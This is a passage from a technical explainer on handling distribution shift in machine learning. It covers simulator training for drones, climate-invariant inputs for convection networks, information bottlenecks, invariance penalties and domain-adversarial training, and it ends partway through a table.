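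Other researchers have managed without abstraction by improving the simulator. The simulator in *HyperDrone* (Eschmann and Loianno, 2026) renders millions of images per second, compared with about 230 for a popular older one. Eschmann and Loianno trained a network on ordinary rendered images of varied indoor scenes, and it steered a real drone back and forth between two target views. The network controlled only the drone's heading. A separate controller did the rest of the flying, using position data from an external tracking system.

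*Crazyflow* (2026) took its training images from a 3D reconstruction of the room where the drone would fly. The drone reached ten goals in a row, and the whole process, reconstruction included, took less than an hour and a half. This removes the distribution shift at its source, but only for a place that the developers can scan beforehand. Neither project attempted acrobatics, so raw images may still be a poor choice for a flip. For simpler flying, varied simulated images are now easy enough to produce that they are an alternative to abstraction.

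### Humidity and temperature in a warmer climate

Climate modelling suits this method because nobody can collect measurements from the climate of 2100. Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns, often about 100 km wide. Storm clouds are much smaller, so a separate component has to estimate how much they heat and moisten each column. A neural network can learn to make this estimate from detailed simulations, but a network trained on one climate tends to fail in a much warmer one.

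Beucler and colleagues tested this with simulations whose surface was 4°C colder than a reference climate, and others whose surface was 4°C warmer. They trained networks on the cold climate and tested them on the warm one. They replaced three inputs:

- *Specific humidity*, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air, became *relative humidity*, the vapour pressure divided by the maximum possible at that temperature. The maximum rises almost exponentially as air warms. If air that can hold 20 grams contains 10, and warmer air that can hold 30 contains 15, the relative humidity is 50% in both cases.
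- Temperature became a measure of *buoyancy*, approximately g(T_parcel − T)/T. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature of the surrounding air, and T_parcel is the temperature that air from near the surface would have if it rose to that height without mixing. Warming raises both temperatures, so their difference changes less than either.
- *Latent heat flux*, the energy that evaporation carries into the air, was divided by how far the air near the surface is from saturation. The result depends mainly on wind and air density.

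To see whether the distributions now overlapped, they used the *Hellinger distance*:

H(p, q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

It is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for distributions that don't overlap at all. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it doesn't depend on the units, so it can compare a shift in grams of vapour with a shift in relative humidity. These are the distances between the cold and warm climates on a simulated planet covered by ocean:

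| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity, middle of the troposphere | 35.1% | 8.2% |
| Temperature, about 1.5 km up | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Temperature, near the top of the troposphere | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| Latent heat flux | 14.5% | 9.9% |

The buoyancy measure made the mismatch worse at high altitude, but the overall benefit was large. The next table gives mean squared errors for models trained on the cold ocean planet. The last column gives errors for a different kind of shift, to a planet with continents and seasons but the same surface cooling.

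| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Neural network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, new inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Neural network, new inputs and regularization | 198 | 483 | 224 |

A network trained directly on the warm climate had an error of 362, so the new inputs eliminated about 97% of the extra error that came from training in the wrong climate. In the cold climate, the networks with and without the new inputs did equally well.

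Going from the cold ocean planet to the cold planet with continents, the new inputs helped the network a great deal, but a linear regression on raw inputs still did better. In the opposite direction, the new inputs raised the network's error from 247 to 312. Beucler and colleagues had chosen them to cope with warming, and there is no reason to expect them to cope with every other change. Adding *regularization*, in this case randomly switching off parts of the network during training and rescaling its inputs, brought the error down to 229.

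### Choosing between candidate measurements

Closer distributions didn't always mean better predictions. Dividing latent heat flux by humidity near the surface brought the cold and warm distributions slightly closer than dividing it by the distance from saturation, but the network generalized less well. For temperature, subtracting the surface temperature left the two distributions 6.2% apart at low altitude, compared with 14.7% for buoyancy. But it worked badly at higher altitudes and made predictions at middle latitudes considerably worse.

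Comparing distributions can mislead for two reasons. Checking inputs one at a time misses changes in how they vary together. And even if the inputs match perfectly, the same input may no longer correspond to the same output. For relative humidity, there is some physical reason to expect that it will, because how close air is to saturation directly affects clouds and rain.

The order of the tests also mattered. Transforming temperature alone seemed to do harm, but it helped once Beucler and colleagues had also transformed humidity, whose larger shift had been hiding the benefit. They therefore recommend starting with the input that matters most and adding the others one by one. To avoid choosing inputs that happened to suit the final test, they ranked the candidates by how well they carried over from the cold climate to the reference climate, and kept the warm climate as a separate check.

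Transforming the inputs can help even when data from the new conditions exist. When the researchers trained networks on both the cold and the warm climate, those with transformed inputs did better in about 95% of comparisons.

### Later tests of the climate inputs

All these errors come from single predictions on stored data. Inside a running climate model, each prediction changes the weather that the network receives next, so small errors can build up. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (Germain, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) tested a network inside a working atmosphere model, using either relative humidity or the raw measure of humidity as input. In a climate 4°C warmer than the one in training, the rainfall error was 0.845 mm a day with relative humidity and 0.976 with the raw measure. This 13% reduction is much smaller than the fivefold reduction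 on stored data, though the two studies used different models and measures. Training on data from the warmer climate also worked, and that network did about equally well in both climates.

In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) compared the hand-made inputs with a network that learns its own climate-invariant representation from unlabelled data. In the training climate, every method had an R² (the share of variation it explains) between 0.72 and 0.75. With 4°C of warming, R² fell to 0.26 with raw inputs, 0.46 with relative humidity and buoyancy, and 0.53 with the learned representation. In a second comparison, with outputs like those in the earlier study, the hand-made and learned inputs did about equally well in the warmer climate.

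The hand-made inputs gave the most consistent results when Liu and O'Gorman repeated the training from different random starting points. But they led to too little rain throughout the tropics, both on average and in the extremes, whereas raw inputs led to too much. Someone planning flood defences might prefer the overestimate. An average score such as R² wouldn't reveal this difference, so the direction of errors is worth checking in the cases that matter most.

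### Deleting the upper atmosphere

An earlier generation of climate networks had the more basic problem of making the simulation crash. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) found in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining* that their simulations broke down within a few days when the network received temperature and humidity at every height.

They traced the problem by calculating how the network's output responded to small changes in each input. One extra gram of vapour per kilogram of air near the top of the troposphere made the network predict more than ten grams of drying per day at every level below, which is physically absurd. Storms carry vapour up to that height and it lasts only a few hours, so in the training data its presence was an excellent sign of rain underneath. The network used the vapour as if it were a cause of the rain, when it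 was a consequence.

This shortcut is harmless on stored data, but it fails in a running simulation because the network's own predictions shift the distribution of its later inputs. A little extra vapour high up leads the network to predict more rain and heating. The heating makes air rise faster, which brings up more vapour, and the loop continues until an enormous storm fills a single grid cell.

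Brenowitz and Bretherton retrained the network without humidity above roughly the 450-millibar level or temperature above the 225-millibar level. The network's response to the remaining inputs became about ten times weaker, and simulations ran for up to 100 days without crashing. *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-learning Parametrizations of Convection* (2020), a follow-up analysis, found that both sets of inputs had to be removed because removing only one left many unstable patterns.

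After about ten days, the stable version's average net rainfall in the tropics was 40% too low, and the circulation that carries moisture towards the equator had weakened considerably. The network tended to predict light rain everywhere instead of heavy rain in some places and none in others. The missing inputs may have contributed, but this can't be checked against the version that had them, because it crashed within days.

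Brenowitz and Bretherton called their remedy "a rather crude human intervention", and thought that training data with finer time resolution might have made the problem less severe. Later work suggests that deleting inputs is often unnecessary. The network of Germain and colleagues receives humidity and temperature at all 50 levels of its atmosphere model and runs without stability problems. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) reports that a network for cloud processes crashed its simulation after about 1.3 years when the training set had 5 million samples. Every later version was trained on more data and was stable, some for a decade or more. These networks do somewhat different jobs, so the comparison is loose, but it would now make sense to try more data before deleting any inputs.

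### What an abstraction hides

An abstraction can make two situations that call for different actions look identical. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, give the example of the NAO, a small humanoid robot. A simple simulator might treat it as a point with a position and a velocity, which takes four numbers, while a full description takes about 30, including its joint angles. A robot standing firmly and one wobbling after a sharp turn can have the same four numbers, even though the first can safely turn again and the second may fall over if it does.

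In the full description, the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, apart from chance. After the abstraction, they generally aren't:

P(next state | current state, action) ≠ P(next state | current state, action, earlier states and actions)

The past contains clues to what the abstraction removed. Four numbers can't show that the robot is wobbling, but a record of the last second would show the sharp turn that caused it. Suppose the robot is steady 80% of the time, and a fast turn makes it fall whenever it isn't. Without memory, a policy must either let the robot fall in 20% of fast turns or always turn slowly, but with memory it can slow down only when the robot is unsteady.

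The drone controller already used this remedy. Each track includes a point's recent movement, and the network receives a history of eight visual and inertial observations, because speed can't be determined from a single frame.

Deng and colleagues developed a method called ASTRA, which uses a recurrent network, a type of network with memory, to correct the simple simulator with recordings from the real robot. The network learns to predict the robot's next position and velocity, its reward and its own next internal state. The policy then trains in the corrected simulator and acts on that internal state. On a real NAO, the results were as follows:

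| Method | Reached the end of a maze | Kicked a ball into a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, no correction | 27% | 7% |
| Simple simulator with random variation | 33% | 12% |
| Correction with memory, predicting only the next position and velocity | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

ASTRA's policy took a longer route through the maze than the uncorrected one, which tended to cut corners too tightly for a walking robot, though a point could have got round them. This can't be attributed to memory alone, since both corrected versions also used real-world data. For the maze, the researchers recorded 50 real runs and turned them into 200 by rotating and shifting them.

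The amount of detail in the simulator also mattered. In simulated tests with a larger humanoid, the crudest abstraction left out the arms and treated the upper body as a single rigid piece. The humanoid fell almost at once under policies transferred without a learned correction. Every method did better with a simulator that kept the whole body and left out only the forces. Deng and colleagues note that a history may not be enough when the abstraction removes too much, and they have no way yet to tell in advance how much is too much. A history can only reveal things that have already affected the robot's movements, so if the abstraction leaves out a patch of ice, the history will contain no sign of it until the robot starts to slip.

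## Training a model to keep only the information it needs

Relative humidity was a good input for climate models because physicists knew what warming would change. When nobody has that knowledge, a model can learn what to discard during training. It learns an internal representation Z of its input X, and a penalty discourages Z from carrying more information about X than the prediction needs.

### The information bottleneck objective

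Without a penalty, the model could keep everything about the label Y by simply copying the whole input. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, therefore limits how much Z may reveal about X:

maximise I(Z; Y) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ I_c

Here I_c is the limit in bits. It is easier to train with a price per bit than with a fixed limit, so the usual form is

maximise I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

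The weight β is an exchange rate. At β = 0.1, an extra bit about the input is worth keeping only if it brings at least a tenth of a bit about the label. (Some papers put the weight on the other term, so that a larger β means less compression.)

Suppose each photograph shows a cat or a dog in one of eight rooms, and all combinations are equally common. A representation that records only the animal holds one bit about the photograph and one bit about the label. One that also records the room holds four bits about the photograph but still only one about the label. At β = 0.1, the first scores 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 and the second scores 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, so training favors leaving out the room.

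### The variational version

Mutual information is hard to calculate for images because it depends on how the codes for all possible inputs are distributed. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise:

1. *A noisy encoder.* A network reads the input x and puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The code is z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. Noise limits the information, because the decoder can't reliably tell apart two inputs whose means are closer together than the noise.
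2. *A prediction loss.* A second network, the decoder, estimates the probability q(y | z) of each label. This gives I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y | z)]. The label's own uncertainty H(Y) is fixed, so the bound rises when the decoder gives the correct label a higher probability, as in ordinary classification.
3. *A penalty for departing from a fixed prior.* The designer chooses a distribution r(z) that doesn't depend on the input, usually a standard normal. Then I(X; Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))], where p(z | x) is the distribution of codes for one input. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far that distribution departs from the prior.

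Training minimises the average of

−log q(y | z) + β KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))

For a code consisting of one Gaussian number and a standard normal prior, the penalty in bits is

KL = (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2)

If the encoder outputs a Gaussian with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its KL divergence from a standard normal is about 5.5 bits. Raising the standard deviation to 1 lowers the divergence to 2.9 bits. Training therefore favors the noisier code unless the extra precision improves the prediction by more than 2.6β bits, where β is the weight on the divergence. The divergence is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but if every input gets that distribution, the code carries no information about the input.

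The penalty can overstate how much information the code contains about the input. If the encoder gave every input a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty would be 2.9 bits even though the code would contain none.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound on the code's information was roughly 10 to 100 bits. Above 0.01 the error rose steeply, because the code then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The test digits came from the same distribution as the training digits, so this result is about overfitting and is little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

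Finding a good β usually takes several training runs. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) describes an alternative that takes less computation, a single network that receives the level of compression as an extra input. That network's average accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 57.3% for networks trained separately at each of eight levels.

### Why compression might help with unfamiliar inputs

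The main theoretical argument comes from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. If Z keeps everything that X reveals about Y, and N affects Z only through X, then

I(Z; N) ≤ I(X; Z) − I(X; Y)

The code can hold information about nuisances only if it can store more than the label requires. In the example with cats and dogs, a four-bit code can hold three bits about the room. A one-bit code that identifies the animal has no space left, so a change in how often each room appears can't affect its predictions.

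This argument covers only things that varied in training. For the robot that learned under only white ceilings, ceiling colour carried zero bits in training, so the penalty did nothing to make the encoder insensitive to it. The code could change completely under a black ceiling. A bottleneck therefore works best when the nuisances already vary in the training data, even if their exact values in deployment are new.

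### How a bottleneck can keep the shortcut

A shortcut isn't a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, because in training it does predict the label. In the earlier example with a core feature C and a shortcut S, the shortcut carries 0.53 bits about the label in training and the core feature only 0.28. Storing either takes one bit. Here are the options if the code must either keep a feature whole or drop it:

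| Code keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label in training | Best choice when β is | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | 1.83 | 0.64 | below 0.13 | 90% | 20% |
| S only | 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.53 | 90% | 20% |
| C only | 1 | 0.28 | never | 80% | 80% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | above 0.53 | 50% | 50% |

No value of β makes the code keep C alone. With light compression, the code keeps both features, but the best predictor still follows S. Tighter compression removes C and leaves S. Compression strong enough to remove S as well leaves the code empty, although an empty code would do better after the shift than one that contains S.

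The shortcut is often simpler than the core feature, which gives it a further advantage. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) gives the example of Colored-MNIST, a digit dataset in which colour predicts the label in training but not in testing. Colour has lower entropy than shape, so it takes fewer bits to keep. Ordinary training has a similar bias. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows that when a small network has to learn a nonlinear rule from data that also contain a simple shortcut, the shortcut competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it.

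Another version of the penalty counts only information beyond the label, I(X; Z | Y). *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses it because strong compression may otherwise remove useful features along with nuisances. This version would still favor S over C, penalizing S by 0.47 bits and C by 0.72, because S matches the training labels more closely.

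### Adding an invariance condition

Data from more than one domain is needed to have a chance of detecting that S is unreliable. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) combine the bottleneck with the condition that, roughly, a given value of Z should imply the same label probabilities in every training domain.

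Suppose S matches the label 95% of the time in one hospital and 85% in another, while C matches it 80% of the time in both. Only C meets the condition. If S matched the label 90% of the time in both hospitals, it would meet the condition too, and the training data would not reveal any problem with relying on it.

One way to measure a violation is I(Y; D | Z), the information that the domain D adds about the label once Z is known. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* uses this as a penalty. In the hospital example, the penalty is zero for C and 0.02 bits for S, but S predicts the label better by 0.25 bits. C would score better than S only if the penalty had at least about 12 times the weight of the prediction term. With little data, sampling error could easily hide a difference of 0.02 bits.

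Ahuja and colleagues show that invariance alone isn't enough either. Suppose C determines the label exactly, and S is a copy of C that is wrong 10% of the time. A classifier can give S some weight and still make no mistakes in training, so it meets the invariance condition in every domain. If S then takes an extreme value in deployment, it can outweigh C. The bottleneck prevents this because keeping both features takes 1.47 bits, while keeping only C takes 1 bit.

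Developers often don't know which kind of shortcut they have, so the combined method includes both penalties. It minimises

Σₑ ( Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rₑ(wΦ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) )

where Φ is the model's output and Rₑ is the error in domain e. The middle term takes the gradient with respect to a scaling factor w, at w = 1. It is large when rescaling the output would reduce the error in one domain, which means that the model isn't the best predictor there. The variance of the output stands in for its information content, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance.

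The guarantees for this method cover linear models. For classification, they also require the core features to stay within the range of values seen in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that when the core features separate the training classes with a clear gap and can take new values in deployment, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Several boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify cases in the gap differently, and compression can't determine which boundary is right.

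Their experiments gave these accuracies under distribution shift:

| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape determines the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, colour adds information about a noisy label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
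| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The second row resembles the example with C and S. With two possible labels, the bottleneck alone did no better than guessing, and the invariance condition produced the rest of the gain. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did best.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, developed another way to combine invariance with an information bottleneck, for nonlinear classifiers. The invariance condition, like the bottleneck, is written in terms of mutual information. The method did much better than invariance alone on synthetic data.

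### Later tests on new domains

The gains on photographs have not held up well. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, retrained many methods under one protocol and tested them on domains absent from training. These are the accuracies with a ResNet-50 network:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
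| PACS | 84.1% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| VLCS | 74.5% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
| OfficeHome | 67.1% | 65.6% | 58.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.0% | 50.3% | 42.8% |
| Average | 68.7% | 68.3% | 64.8% |

The bottleneck improved accuracy on Terra Incognita by 1.3 points, compared with 6.6 in the original experiments. Chen and Seghouane were testing these methods as competitors to their own, so more tuning might have helped. But *Moment Alignment* (2025) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that invariant risk minimisation and its variants don't improve on ordinary training unless the test domains are similar enough to the training domains.

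Some recent results are more favourable. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) reports consistent gains for a model that handles images and text across 30 kinds of distribution shift, with no loss on familiar inputs. In robotics, *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that bottlenecks improved manipulation policies on the CortexBench and LIBERO benchmarks. However, standard LIBERO scores are weak evidence of robustness, because models can memorise the object positions.

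The choice of bottleneck also matters. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a simulated network of 64 variables, in which models had to infer one hidden variable after large shifts in the others. One bottleneck explained 57% of the variation in the hidden variable, while a variational bottleneck explained 12%. A Bayesian network without a bottleneck did worse than always guessing the average.

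These results don't justify expecting a bottleneck to improve OOD accuracy by default. Trying one takes little extra time, since it added no measurable training time in Chen and Seghouane's tests. Developers should judge it on a domain they kept out of both training and the choice of β.

### Masking part of a learned code at test time

A developer can also discard information after training, by deleting parts of the learned code. Schoots and Cope (2023), in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tested whether the entropy of each bit shows which parts to delete. A bit that equals 1 with probability p has entropy

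H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A bit that is on for half the images has an entropy of 1, and one that is on for 1% of them has an entropy of 0.08. Schoots and Cope suspected that a model learns rare features poorly. If a certain tree appears in only one training photograph, the model may recognise that exact pattern of pixels but not the same tree in other photographs.

Schoots and Cope trained 51 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In each pair, an encoder turned an image into a code of 64 to 512 bits, and a second network used the code to pick the original image out of a set of 3, 5, 10 or 20. They then replaced some of the bits with 0.5, halfway between off and on, without retraining the networks. They chose the bits with the lowest entropy, those with the highest, or a random selection.

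These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when they masked up to a quarter of the bits:

| Bits masked | CIFAR-10 (familiar) | Tissue images | MNIST digits | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | −2.0 | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| Random | +2.5 | +3.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 | −7.8 | −16.6 | −18.5 |

Removing low-entropy bits clearly worked better than removing random bits on MNIST, but worse on the tissue images. Across the three unfamiliar datasets, low-entropy masking improved results by an average of 3.5 points and random masking by 3.2, so much of the benefit may come from masking itself rather than from the choice of bits. Masking even helped on familiar images, and Schoots and Cope could not explain why.

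The results also varied greatly between models. Masking about a quarter of the bits, chosen by lowest entropy, raised the scores of models trained to choose among five images by 22.2 points on MNIST and 13.8 on plant leaves, but lowered the scores of those trained to choose among ten by about three points on each. Masking more than a quarter was almost always harmful.

Low-entropy masking removes different information than a bottleneck does. Rare features take up few bits on average, so a bottleneck can keep them using little capacity, while this mask deletes them first. The mask wouldn't remove the shortcut S, which is on half the time and so has the maximum entropy of one bit. Someone who wants to mask a frozen model's code should compare the mask with random masking and test on data from the intended setting.

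### Limiting what a control policy observes over time

A robot or game-playing agent makes many observations in a row, and much of each one is predictable from the last. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) therefore trains the agent to maximise its reward while its sequence of codes over a whole episode contains at most C bits of information about the sequence of states.

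In place of a fixed prior, the method uses a learned model m that predicts the next code from the current code and action. If φ is the encoder, the cost at each step is

log φ(z_t | s_t) − log m(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where s_t is the state and a_{t−1} the previous action. The agent pays only for what it failed to predict. The code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 cost 5.5 bits against the standard normal prior. If the agent had predicted a mean of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same code would cost 0.64 bits.

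The agent can also save bits by changing its behaviour. In simulated driving, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, so keeping away from traffic saved bits.

At 0.3 bits per observation on a simulated walking task, the method achieved a return of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network reached 1,978, and bottlenecks that compressed each observation separately reached about 530. Compressed policies also performed better than uncompressed ones with missing observations, deliberate interference, heavier bodies and lower friction.

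Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if the agent stops observing and relies entirely on its predictions, its expected return falls by at most

R_max √(C/2)

where R_max is the highest possible return and C is measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). This guarantee is useful only for very small budgets. At C = 2 the possible loss is already the whole return, and a policy that spends 0.3 bits on each of 100 observations uses about 21 nats. The experiments are better evidence of robustness than the bound.

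Policies that use few bits often get less reward on the tasks they trained on. They also risk doing badly in new situations, because they learned which observations to use from the training tasks. For example, a policy may take in too little information about a new kind of obstacle.

### Losing the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs

A representation that keeps only what the task needs may lose the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove this for an idealised case. If all the training data come from one domain and compression is complete, the representation keeps no information about the features that identify the domain. For example, if every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another, so the representation leaves it out.

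With detectors set to a true positive rate of 95%, models trained on medical images had a false positive rate of 53% when the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits. These models were trained without an explicit bottleneck, so a strong penalty could make detection even worse.

Yang and colleagues compared two sources of features for detection, across several single-domain datasets. In this table, lower is better:

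| Features | False positives, inputs from another domain | False positives, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet fine-tuned on the single domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| General pretrained network, no fine-tuning | 0.9% | 79.7% |

One recommended approach combines two checks. A general pretrained network first rejects the original image if it is too far from its nearest neighbours among the training images. A detector based on the specialised model then looks for new classes among the images that pass. This approach would also suit a model with a bottleneck, because the first check doesn't depend on the compressed code.

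## Training a representation that looks the same in every domain

A bottleneck limits only the amount of information a representation keeps. Developers who have inputs from two domains can control which information is dropped by training the encoder to remove whatever distinguishes the domains. The goal is a domain-invariant representation, which has the same distribution in every domain considered. A predictor trained on one domain would then receive no unfamiliar representations from the other.

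### How domain-adversarial training works

Suppose a developer has labelled scans from hospital A (the *source* domain) and unlabelled scans from hospital B (the *target* domain). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a method that uses three networks:

1. An encoder turns each scan into a representation z.
2. A label predictor estimates the diagnosis from z. It learns only from hospital A's scans, because hospital B's have no labels.
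3. A domain predictor guesses from z which hospital the scan came from. It learns from both hospitals' scans.
4. The encoder learns to lower the label predictor's error and raise the domain predictor's error.

The encoder therefore minimises

L_label − α L_domain

while the domain predictor minimises L_domain. The weight α sets how strongly the encoder works against the domain predictor.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain predictor lets all three networks learn in one ordinary training run. It passes z forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −α on the way back. If increasing some number in z would help the domain predictor, the encoder learns to decrease it. The later paper *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the intended end point as a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the domain predictor can do better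 by changing alone.

If training succeeds, the domain predictor does no better than chance. A blank representation would have the same effect, but the label term penalises it. After training, the developer discards the domain predictor and uses the other two networks at hospital B.

### What the theory guarantees

The usual justification for this method is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Leaving aside the error from having limited data, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write it as

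R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d + λ

where R_T(h) is the error of classifier h in the target domain. The three terms on the right are:

- *R_S(h)*, the error in the source domain, which the developer can measure.
- *d*, the distance between the domains. Take any two classifiers that the model could learn, and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The largest such difference is d. Estimating it takes inputs from both domains but no labels.
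- *λ*, the lowest total error that any single classifier of the same type could achieve on the two domains together. Measuring it takes labels from the target domain, which the developer doesn't have.

With a source error of 5%, a distance of 0.03 and a λ of 0.02, the target error is at most 10%.

The domain predictor's accuracy gives a rough estimate of d. If the predictor identifies the right hospital with probability a on an equal mix of scans from two hospitals, then the fraction of scans whose representations fall in some set differs between the hospitals by 2a − 1. At 75% accuracy the difference is 0.5, which is large enough to make the bound nearly useless. At 50% it is zero, though a stronger domain predictor might still find a difference.

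Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms but doesn't account for λ. Johansson and colleagues prove that encoding the inputs can raise λ but can't lower it. The developer may therefore see the measurable part of the bound shrink while the true error grows.

### Damage that the bound can't detect

In an example from Johansson and colleagues, each input consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is positive when the second number is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. The encoder is allowed to keep only one of the two numbers.

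Each number has the same distribution in both domains, so d is zero whichever one the encoder keeps. Each number predicts the source labels perfectly, since a negative first number always goes with a positive label in the source domain. In the target domain, a classifier that uses the second number is always right and one that uses the first is always wrong. λ is 0 for the second number and 1 for the first, but the developer can't tell which number has the lower λ without target labels.

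Discarding the second number turns covariate shift into concept shift, just as deleting wetness did in the stopping-distance model. An invertible encoder, whose input can be reconstructed from its output, would avoid this, but it would also keep everything that distinguishes the domains.

Ordinary training wouldn't have solved this problem either. Johansson and colleagues point out that no method could choose the right number from these data, because both candidates fit equally well. Someone would have to know how the features arise, as the physicists did with relative humidity.

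An encoder can also do damage by mapping different groups of inputs to the same representations. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive in the upper half of that range. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive in the lower half. A classifier that labels everything from −0.5 to 1.5 as positive is always right in both domains.

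Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but the upper half is labeled positive in the source and negative in the target. Every classifier's error rates in the two domains therefore add up to 100%, so lowering its source error raises its target error by the same amount.

### When label frequencies differ

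Matching the representations also causes errors when the label is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose half the patients at hospital A have a disease and only 10% of those at hospital B do. If the representation has the same distribution at both hospitals, any predictor that uses it must flag the same share of patients at both. A predictor that makes no mistakes at hospital A flags half the patients at each hospital, so at least 40% of its answers at hospital B are wrong. Flagging fewer patients moves some of the errors to hospital A, but the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

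Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and the target. The bound applies when the labels differ between domains by at least as much as the representations do. The distance d_JS is the square root of the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the average of their entropies. For 50% and 10% positives, the average distribution has 30% positives, so the divergence is

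0.881 − ½ (1 + 0.469) = 0.147 bits

The divergence is measured in bits because the paper gives it a maximum of 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. When the representations match, the second distance is zero, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.147/2, or about 7.3%.

This is far weaker than the 40% from counting flagged patients. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight. In their example with the two ranges, the labels are equally common in both domains, so the bound is zero even though the errors add up to 100%. A developer should therefore treat the formula as a warning and not use it to estimate how large the errors will be.

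Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer digit recognition between three datasets with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source dataset kept improving. The decline fits the theory, though other side effects of long adversarial training could contribute. Stopping early would help, but choosing when to stop requires some labelled target examples.

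If only the base rate differs between the hospitals, an ordinary model with a corrected base rate would work better than a matched representation. Johansson and colleagues suggest a milder penalty that applies only where target inputs are common and source inputs are rare. When the same kinds of scan occur at both hospitals in different proportions, this penalty is close to zero and barely changes the model.

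### Choosing what to match

Matching the overall distribution of z is only one kind of invariance. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) shows that the right kind depends on how the data arise. The paper assumes that some unwanted factor affects the input without causing the label, and that its association with the label varies between domains.

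| How the data arise | Example | What should be the same in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Eye disease changes a photograph of the retina | The distribution of z among cases with the same label |
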